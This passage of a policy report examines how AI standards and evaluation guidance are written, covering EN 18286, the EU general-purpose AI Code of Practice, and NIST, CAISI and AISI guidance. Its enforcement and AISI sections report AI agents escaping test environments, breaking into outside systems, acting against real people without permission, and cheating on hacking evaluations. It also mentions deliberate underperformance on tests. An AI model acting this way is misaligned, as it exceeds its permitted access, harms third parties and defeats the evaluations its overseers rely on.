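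With the shortcut, JTC 21 publishes the draft if enough countries approve it at the Enquiry, and leaves the engineer's comment for the next version. CEN's guidance had long warned that the committee might skip the Formal Vote. It tells countries to vote yes at the Enquiry only if they could accept the draft even if their comments weren't adopted. Spain would have to choose between accepting a faulty test and opposing the whole standard, and opposing it would achieve nothing if most other countries approved.

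CEN and CENELEC promised to start work on the next version immediately after publication, but they set no date for finishing it. If the Commission cites the standard in the meantime, a company using the faulty test will benefit from the presumption of conformity.

The Commission could refuse to cite the standard. In November 2025 its representatives confirmed that they would assess each requested standard before the Enquiry. This early assessment is sensible if the Enquiry draft may become the final text, and it can catch serious problems. The Commission had reviewed a draft on cybersecurity and asked for so many improvements that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. But an assessment before the Enquiry cannot take account of mistakes that people find during it.

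### EN 18286 and the Formal Vote

The first standard to emerge was EN 18286, on quality management, which covers Article 17 of the AI Act. It is a process standard, requiring a company to have procedures for tasks such as managing data, monitoring a system after release and reporting serious incidents. Verification and validation take up about one page of more than 50 in the Enquiry draft, according to the contents list in CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Even providers of high-risk systems have to look elsewhere for the tests themselves.

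The working group agreed unanimously on the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the technical boards began their meeting, so it did not need the new drafting group. The Enquiry began on 30 October, according to Longterm Wiki, and ended on 22 January 2026.

JTC 21 did not use the shortcut for this standard. Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, reports in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) that the national members approved EN 18286 in the Formal Vote. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue.

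CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced the standard, gave no reason for holding the vote. The most likely explanation is that the text had changed. The Enquiry draft covered a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. The later version adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that market high-risk systems or put them into service, and it drops "improvement" from the list of what it covers. If JTC 21 had published the revised text without a vote, countries would have been bound by wording they had never approved. There was also less hurry by then, because the Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

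CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The standard began to give companies a presumption of conformity on 14 October, when the Commission's decision to cite it took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026).

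The whole process took 177 weeks, or almost 41 months, from the Commission's first request, only three months less than ISO/IEC 23894 took. The working group spent 125 of those weeks agreeing on a draft, but it did not have the final text of the law for the first 14 months. The shortcut could have saved at most the 20 weeks between the end of the Enquiry and the end of the Formal Vote. The other emergency measure addressed drafting, which took most of the time.

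### The other requested standards

JTC 21 had not used the shortcut for any other standard by 21 October 2026 either. On that date, the Parliament's research service described every requested standard except EN 18286 as still in development. The table compares a more detailed account from Danish Standards in July with the plans ETUC reported in late 2025.

| Subject | Draft | Plan in late 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
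|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Finish the draft by mid-December | In consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Resolve comments by end of January | In consultation until 30 July |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Start Enquiry on 23 January | In consultation until 20 August |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Start Enquiry on 11 February | Not on the Danish list |
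| Evaluating computer vision | prEN 18281 | Collect comments on a working draft until 17 December | Enquiry over, new vote to follow |
| Types of computer vision task | prEN 18288 | Collect comments on a working draft until 17 December | In consultation until 16 July |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Produce a working draft by early 2026 | With the Commission, Enquiry due in September |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Produce a working draft by early 2026 | With the Commission, Enquiry due in September |
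| Conformity assessment | No number given | Start Enquiry by February | Not on the Danish list |

JTC 21 also relies on work led by ISO and IEC, including standards on logging and on evaluating language-processing systems. In December 2025 the logging standard was at the enquiry stage and the language-processing standard was still a committee draft.

The new schedule soon slipped. The draft on logging, transparency and human oversight was supposed to start its Enquiry in January. A 12-week Enquiry would have ended in April, but the Danish consultation ran until 20 August. The drafts on bias and datasets were further behind. If their Enquiries began in September as planned and lasted 12 weeks, they are ending about now, in December 2026. JTC 21 could hardly publish either draft by the end of the year, even without a Formal Vote.

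The draft on evaluating computer vision, the furthest along after EN 18286, was also heading for a second vote once the working group had dealt with the comments. In both cases, JTC 21 chose to work through the comments before publication. It could still use the shortcut for the drafts whose consultations closed in July and August.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

A separate dispute concerned who was writing the standards. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was allowing JTC 21 to work in secret. The public could not see the minutes of its meetings or find out which interests its experts represented. The group also argued that large technology companies dominated the committee. It wanted JTC 21 to follow rules on balance, transparency and conflicts of interest like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

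The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure came from a survey by the inclusiveness task group. Outsiders couldn't easily check it, because the results were on a platform that requires a login, and the platform's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" may also be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that company experts can have far more time for the work, so a head count doesn't measure influence.

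Some evidence also supports the Commission's side. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, has experts in every JTC 21 working group and receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU for all its standards work. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) gives ANEC's view that EN 18286 means stronger safeguards for consumers. The Commission also argued that conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and much of the expertise with them.

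The Commission's case for keeping the working papers closed was weaker. It argued that the 2024 court ruling on access to harmonised standards did not apply to drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the standard. It also said that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. But the public cannot influence a standard after it has become law, and without the minutes it is hard to find out who argued for a particular requirement.

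In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission that the court had not decided whether the public had a right to see agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the content of standards before approving them, and was working to bring in more civil society groups. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards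 for AI* (2026).

The finding concerns the Commission's supervision. The Ombudsman has no power over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, so the finding does not settle whether companies had too much influence over the drafts. The complaint also came three months before the emergency measures and was not about handpicked drafters.

### How the delay changed the law

On 19 November 2025, five weeks after the technical boards adopted their measures, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that included postponing the high-risk duties until standards and other support were available. The final law instead starts the duties on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products.

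The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted the law on 29 June 2026 (*Voting result*, 2026). The Official Journal of the European Union published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. The missing standards were one of the official reasons for the postponement, according to the Parliament's research service.

The deadline was supposed to speed up the committee, but it was moved because the committee was late. Fixed dates are probably still better than the Commission's first idea, which was to make the start of the duties depend on the standards. Companies that wanted to put off the duties would then have had a reason to slow down the drafting, and some of them have experts on the committee. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports on the Commission's October 2026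 proposals to make the whole standards system faster and give smaller companies a larger role.

JTC 21 may now be able to finish without the shortcut. EN 18286 took 38 weeks from the end of its Enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the standards on risk management and cybersecurity in about April 2027, and those on bias and datasets in about September. Companies would have roughly three months to apply the last two before the first duties begin.

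## How the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was written

For general-purpose models, the AI Act provides for a code of practice, which is quicker to produce than a harmonised standard. The Act gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, nine months to produce one. Independent experts wrote the code, and no national standards body voted on it. The code came out on 10 July 2025, 49 weeks after the AI Office first invited people to take part. The working group behind EN 18286 took 125 weeks to agree on a draft.

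The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The rules on testing for dangerous capabilities are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers only models with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Experts wrote the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

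### Three drafts and a final text

According to the European Commission, the AI Office opened its call for participants on 30 July 2024, a public consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off on 30 September. Attendees included model developers, companies that build on the models, academics and civil society groups.

The participants split into four working groups, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists their subjects. One group worked on transparency and copyright. The other three worked on systemic risk: one on identifying and assessing it, one on reducing it by technical means, and one on reducing it through company governance.

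The AI Office picked a chair for each group, and vice-chairs where needed, from experts who had applied. The European Commission's original call made the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for "synthesising submissions", which in practice meant they drafted the text. Participants could comment during a meeting or in writing within two weeks. The European Commission explained that they could also question the chairs and answer polls in the meetings on the first draft, but they did not vote on the text.

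| Text | Published | Written comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 submissions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Until 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Until 30 March 2025 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None |

The Spanish engineer from the earlier example would have had easier access to this process, since she could have sent her objection straight to the chairs without going through a national body. But if the chairs had rejected it, no country could have voted against the text on her behalf.

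The chairs wrote the first draft themselves, with support from the AI Office, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs said they had refined the commitments and measures after reading the feedback, while keeping the code's objectives.

The schedule still slipped. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* reports that the chairs had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February but then asked for more time. The code was finished about ten weeks after the Act's early May deadline. MediaLaws puts the delay at three months, probably because the AI Office had originally expected to finish in April. The duties began on 2 August 2025, so companies had the final text for only 23 days before they had to comply, although the Commission could not yet fine them.

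More than three months passed between the last deadline for written comments and publication. The chairs kept revising the code and held further meetings, but they did not publish a fourth draft, so participants could not comment on the exact wording that companies now follow. Under JTC 21's shortcut, people could at least have seen the final wording in advance.

### Separate workshops for model providers

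Companies that develop general-purpose models had an extra way to influence the code. They could join the working groups like everyone else, but the AI Office also invited them, as the code's "main addressees", to separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission held these workshops under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. All participants in the wider process could read a high-level version of the minutes.

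Some on the industry side wanted providers to have a more prominent role. An article published by the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, argued that providers deserved one because they knew the technology, and that the chairs were "academically skewed". It warned that the code might not work in practice if other participants hijacked the process.

The argument about expertise is strong for some parts of the chapter, because few people outside the leading companies know how much a week of extra prompting and tool-building adds to a model's score. The argument is weaker for the rules on outside evaluators, where the companies were helping to decide who would check their own work. Outsiders can't tell from the high-level minutes whether any company asked for an exception, or which one did.

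For the last round, the European Commission announced separate workshops for providers and member states, and said it planned to invite civil society too. This partly addressed the complaint about unequal access, but the code's structure was already in place. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later praised the result, as quoted by ASIS International: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs." Critics of the workshops could cite that statement in support of their complaint.

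### What the chapter requires of an evaluation

Companies that follow the chapter test a model several times. During development, they run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points they choose, for example after a certain amount of training. Before release, they carry out a full risk assessment, which must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. They repeat the assessment if something undermines their reasons for thinking the model acceptably safe. For its most capable models, a company must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

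The tests in a full assessment must have internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity (the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. The chapter suggests ways to show each of these, including large enough samples, blind grading and repeated runs under different conditions. It sets no minimum sample size, so it is unclear whether the 48-question test described earlier would pass.

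The rules on elicitation are more demanding. Testers have to try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model. If a company's risk scenario includes a criminal group that can retrain a model and connect it to hacking tools, the testers have to match those skills. This rule is well designed because the required effort rises as attackers improve, but each company writes its own scenarios, so a company that imagines only unskilled attackers can make less effort. Testers also have to test the model with the kind of tools and scaffolding that customers will use, and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms.

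According to the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and testers should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. This guidance is more concrete than anything in EN 18286 but still far from a test specification.

#### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators must also test the model before release, with two exceptions. A company can skip this testing if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. It shows this partly by comparing the two models' benchmark scores. It can also skip the testing if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

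The second exception is understandable, because qualified evaluators are scarce and a strict rule could block a release for lack of them. It also makes the duty weakest for the newest kinds of risk, which almost nobody outside the companies is qualified to evaluate yet.

A reference model can be any model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, as long as the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have gone through the full assessment. The comparison becomes less useful to companies over time, because a new frontier model will usually outscore these older models.

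After release, companies give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, again including the version with the fewest safeguards. The companies promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days.

#### The Model Report

A company sends the AI Office its results in a Model Report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The report describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation, compares scores with human baselines where there are any, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. McCaslin and colleagues ask for much of this in STREAM. The random samples are especially useful because a reader can spot where a model refused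 to answer or exploited a scoring error, which an average score doesn't show.

The public sees much less. Companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. An academic who could have found a mistake in a test may therefore never see the test, so most informed criticism has to come from the AI Office and the evaluators to whom the company gave access.

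### How "state of the art" keeps the duty current

The chapter requires evaluations and elicitation that are "at least state-of-the-art", and it names no benchmark that would later need replacing. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best "at any given point in time", and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Read literally, these definitions mean that a company can't meet the requirement by doing what its competitors do.

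A company might have tested a model in July 2025 with one of the hardest biology benchmarks then available. If its newer models score near the top of the scale by 2026, and researchers have published a harder test with better statistics, the old benchmark is no longer at the forefront. The company then needs a better one for its next release, without anyone having to amend the chapter. It may also have to update the Model Report for the model it has already released, if the improvement in evaluation methods is material and undermines the case that the model is safe.

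A company can use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk. For example, if a model fails an easy test of laboratory knowledge, the company doesn't need to give it a harder one.

The chapter doesn't specify, though, how soon a new method becomes compulsory, whether other researchers must have confirmed it first, or what happens when experts disagree. For example, it's unclear whether a company fell below the state of the art if in March 2026 it wasn't yet using the statistical models NIST had proposed in February. Some of the best methods may also be kept secret by a competitor or a government agency, and a company can't be expected to copy those.

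Companies have to record why they chose a method and give that record to the AI Office on request. This makes disputes easier to resolve, but companies still don't know in advance what will be enough. The effect on research could be positive or negative, because a company that publishes a harder test raises the requirement for its rivals, which is a reason to publish, but also for itself.

Nor does the clause make results comparable, since two companies can use different methods that are both at the forefront.

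The clause also moves some of the decisions to a smaller group. About 1,000 people could comment on the drafts, but the meaning of "state of the art" in a given year now depends on the AI Office and its talks with the companies. In their statement on the final chapter, the chairs asked the AI Office to give continuous guidance on how to comply as the technology developed. They also asked it to set up a foresight unit, because following the frontier was then "nobody's job".

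### Signatories, legal effect and review

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta publicly declined to sign, and the list contains no major Chinese developer.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories can rely on the code to do this, while other companies have to show in some other way that they meet the same legal duties. This status is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, but it gave companies a reason to sign years before such a standard could exist. Governments approved the code after the experts had finished it, so they assessed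 it as a whole rather than negotiating it line by line.

The chairs had recommended regular updates, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. The European Commission accepted the first part. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined process for doing so. The first review is due by July 2027. As of September 2026, the Commission had not mentioned any revision on its page about the code.

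In December 2026 the text is 17 months old, or about three model generations using the shorter generation length given earlier and one and a half using the longer. If every review produced a new text, fixed a month before publication, the content would be on average 13 months old, compared with 42 months for a formal standard on a five-year cycle. But a review can also end with no changes. That would most affect the fixed parts, such as the 20 business days for testing and the list of four risks, because the term "state of the art" doesn't update them.

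The training threshold, which is set in the Act rather than the code, is also becoming outdated. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or find another way to identify frontier models. Otherwise, rules written for 5 to 15 companies could apply to many more.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office explained in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers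 related to AI Act obligations* that it would still begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers where these fell short.

It used them within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave to outside evaluators and what they did with the evaluators' recommendations. These questions concern the part of the chapter that leaves companies the most room to do little.

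During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

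Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes testing before release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The chapter supports the second view in spirit, since signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout development, and its security measures include sandboxes to contain models. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, the duty to test during development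 rests largely on the companies' promise.

Other critics worry about whether anyone can check the companies' reports. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others urged EU leaders to enforce the code fully and build the capacity to verify what companies declare, including their evaluation results. The European Commission has taken some steps towards this, including appointing a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission can access a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

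Staffing may be the tighter limit on the AI Office. Before the enforcement powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The chairs had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. Under the "state of the art" standard, the AI Office has to judge each company's methods afresh with every major release. A committee that fixed a test in writing would do that technical work once for all companies.

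## Guidance from government measurement institutes

Some governments employ people to test frontier models, and since 2025 these testers have been writing guidance for others. In the US, NIST is preparing "zero drafts", full texts that it plans to give to a formal standards body as a starting point. An international network of government institutes instead publishes best practice without asking a standards body to approve it.

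### How NIST prepares a zero draft

NIST announced the zero drafts project in March 2025 to address two demands that are hard to meet together. People wanted AI standards quickly, but they also wanted contributions from many experts who don't normally help write standards.

NIST first proposes topics and asks the public which to take up. For each chosen topic, it publishes an outline for comment, then a full draft, which it revises after further comments. It then submits the text to a standards body as a proposal for a new project. Taking part is much easier than joining an ISO committee, because anyone can comment by email and an organisation can hold a listening session where its members give NIST their views.

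NIST offered four topics and chose two: testing, and the documentation of datasets and models. It published an outline on testing in July 2025 and asked for comments by 12 September. The first full draft, on documentation, came a year later. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes templates that would let readers compare one dataset or model with another. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gives the deadline for comments as 16 September 2026.

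On 30 July 2026, NIST's project page still listed the testing document as an outline and submission to a standards body as a future step. NIST also planned to revise the documentation draft after the comment period closed, so neither text could have reached a committee before the autumn.

A week later NIST published a different draft on testing, which it announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The draft sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment to suit an organisation's own needs. NIST did not present it as the missing zero draft, but it overlaps with NIST's own outline, including in its definitions of testing and evaluation. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had already complained of overlapping documents.

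NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes a framework rather than a set of tests. An organisation decides what it wants to find out, turns that into requirements, and chooses suitable methods, such as testing. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. NIST left particular methods to an appendix because it thought the field was "developing too rapidly" to standardise them.

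The result would be a process standard, which should go out of date slowly but can't make two laboratories' results comparable. But under one proposed requirement, evaluators would have to explain how far their results are likely to still apply as time passes and conditions change, which would be useful for frontier models.

### Time saved and time moved

NIST plans to send the testing draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the US in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it and SC 42 accepts, the text goes through the usual ISO and IEC stages. NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor and does not expect to maintain the document.

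To see how much time this might save, suppose NIST submits the documentation draft in December 2026 and SC 42 likes it enough to go straight from the proposal vote to the enquiry vote. The table compares this best case with ISO/IEC 23894, the guide to AI risk management, assuming a 12-week vote on both proposals.

| Period | ISO/IEC 23894 (months) | Zero draft, best case (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Work before the proposal | Unknown | 21 |
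| Vote on the proposal | 3 | 3 |
| Project approval to enquiry draft | 31.5 | 0 |
| Enquiry draft to publication | 12.5 | 12 |
| Total | At least 47 | 36 |

The zero draft would become a standard 12 months after project approval, instead of 44. But it would take 36 months from the start of NIST's work, about 11 months less than the known part of the older project. Most of the drafting time has moved to the period before approval, which ISO doesn't count.

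Drafting is still the right stage to speed up, since it took 125 of the 177 weeks that EN 18286 needed. A public comment round may also be a better place for newcomers to raise basic questions than a committee that is close to agreement. But the best case is unlikely, because NIST expects standards bodies to change its drafts. SC 42's other members can comment on a zero draft like anyone else, but they have no vote on it. Accepting the text unchanged would save them time but leave most of the decisions to an American agency, and rewriting it to make those decisions themselves would lose much of the time saved.

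In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides from 2026, project lead Jesse Dunietz calls the project a pilot and treats it as an open question whether the process will speed up standards or broaden participation.

### CAISI's draft practices for benchmarks

The NIST centre that tests frontier models writes more specific guidance. The title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is the centre's current name, its third since early 2025. The change fits President Trump's campaign to rename AI "super intelligence", described in Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026).

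The centre, then called CAISI, published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026. The draft is for technical staff who test models. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST gave the public 60 days to comment and asked, among other things, which practices were established and which were only emerging.

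CAISI did not plan to publish the comments. Some are available anyway, such as *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), in which researchers at Princeton University pointed CAISI to their work on the reliability of AI agents. But outsiders can't see the whole set, so they can't easily tell whether CAISI overlooked a serious objection. The zero drafts project is more open, since comments on those drafts become part of the public record.

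The centre publishes guidance on one kind of evaluation at a time. Its draft on uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, came out on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Separate documents let the centre update its advice on one kind of test without reopening the rest, but testers have to wait for guidance on the kinds it hasn't yet covered.

### From San Diego to Seoul

CAISI's predecessor founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in November 2024. Its members are institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, together with the European Union.

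In December 2025, CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego, along with representatives of industry and technical organisations. The network published the points of agreement in February 2026, in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for example, that an evaluation needs a clear objective, that others should be able to repeat it, and that its report should state the uncertainty.

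They left several harder questions open, including whether evaluators should start from a risk model, a theory of how the capability they are measuring could lead to harm. They also did not settle what to prioritise when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

The UK, which is coordinating the network in 2026, promised more detailed guidance later in the year. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that guidance on 23 July, after a meeting in Seoul and only seven months after San Diego. The guidance's most recent sources date from May 2026, so its content was about two months old at publication, whereas the content of an ISO standard can be up to a year old.

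The network had a head start because it built on CAISI's January draft. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the early consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. The network also saved time by leaving most of the disputed questions for later. Institutes in Singapore, Canada and France wrote separate papers on three of them. AISI's announcements mention discussions with industry and civil society but no public comment period on the text.

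### What the network tells evaluators to do

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It recommends that, before choosing a test, they write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They should then read some of the questions, check that the leading models don't all score near the top, and work out how many questions they need.

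The network deals with the elicitation dilemma described earlier by treating grading and prompting separately. Evaluators should grade every model the same way, but they can adapt the prompts to each model if they want to measure its best performance. They should record every change they try, why they tried it and what effect it had.

#### Splitting the questions

A tester who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that suit only those questions. To prevent this, the network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. The tester looks closely at two to five questions, uses 70–80% to improve the prompts and settings, and keeps the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

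This is sound advice for a large benchmark but hard to apply to a small one. On the 48-question test described earlier, only 10 to 14 questions would remain for the final score. With a score near one half, the 95% confidence interval would extend 26 to 31 points each way, instead of 14. Keeping 48 questions for the final score would require a test of 160 to 240 questions. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions for tuning is usually what matters. For dangerous-capability tests, where experts may have to write every question, a minimum size for the final set would have been better guidance.

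#### Running the test

Evaluators should record the model version, the company serving it, the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering) and whether safeguards were on. The same model can be less capable when served by one company than by another, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. Evaluators should therefore try a few questions first and compare the results with published scores. A large difference may mean they are testing a degraded copy.

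As in STREAM, evaluators should check automated grades against human ones. They should also keep complete logs and search them for cheating. If a model comments that it is taking a test, the report should say so, although a model that doesn't comment may still have noticed.

The network's instructions on uncertainty are too loose. Evaluators can report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent), but the network does not say whether these should cover variation between questions or only variation between repeated runs.

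### Exclusions and revision

The guidance does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes red teaming, AI agents, assessments that need experts in a particular field, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, human uplift studies, and open-world evaluations. The summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), lists the same exclusions.

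This leaves out many evaluations of frontier models. The guidance covers a multiple-choice test about laboratory work, but not a trial of whether a model helps novices in a real laboratory, or a test in which an agent tries to break into a server. The network refers readers to other documents for some of the subjects it leaves out, and says that some of its own advice also applies to agents.

AISI's own tests show why testers need more detailed guidance on agents. On 21 July 2026, two days before it announced the network's guidance, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skills. It later disclosed that agents in a routine test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. A tester could follow every instruction on grading and sample size and still have such an accident. The network plans to give particular attention to agents in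 its next guidance.

The network has not said how it will keep the first document up to date. Evaluators are supposed to number each version of a test, so that readers can distinguish a new design from a small addition or a corrected bug. The guidance itself has no version number, review date or procedure for proposing changes. The network says only that it may cover the excluded subjects in future publications. An evaluator who reads the document in 2028 won't be able to tell from the text whether the members still endorse it.

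### The UK institute's plan and its software

In September 2026 the British prime minister committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the institute's part in this work on 12 October. AISI argues that risks now arise earlier, while companies are still developing their models, and that some of the practices for managing them have fallen behind. It wants to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but it is not asking for mandatory requirements.

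This order makes sense because if several companies have already used a practice, the committee standardising it can look at evidence of whether it worked. The standard would still have to go through the committee's own stages, so the plan can make useful advice available sooner but would not shorten the formal process.

AISI can also distribute its methods as software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a free program for running tests on language models, and in November it added Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests. According to AISI, governments, companies and academics around the world use its tools.

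Shared software lets evaluators carry out part of the guidance without interpreting it. For example, the network asks evaluators to keep full logs, and Inspect provides a standard way to record them. Two laboratories can also run the same version of a test with the same grading code, instead of each writing its own from a description. When somebody finds a bug, the maintainers can fix it once and release a new version. Among AISI's newer tools, optstop continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough, while Transect helps evaluators follow what an agent did.

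Software can spread a bad choice just as easily. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to be improving. If many laboratories kept the same low default limit, they would all underestimate the models in the same way, and their agreement might look like confirmation. Outsiders can find such problems in open code, but only if they check the settings as well as the scores.

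### The White House testing framework

While CAISI was publishing its drafts, other parts of the US government were preparing secret tests. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework to test the hacking skills of the most advanced models. According to *白宫将于周二会晤AI巨头 讨论前沿模型安全测试框架* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, the order made the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responsible for creating classified benchmarks. Participating companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

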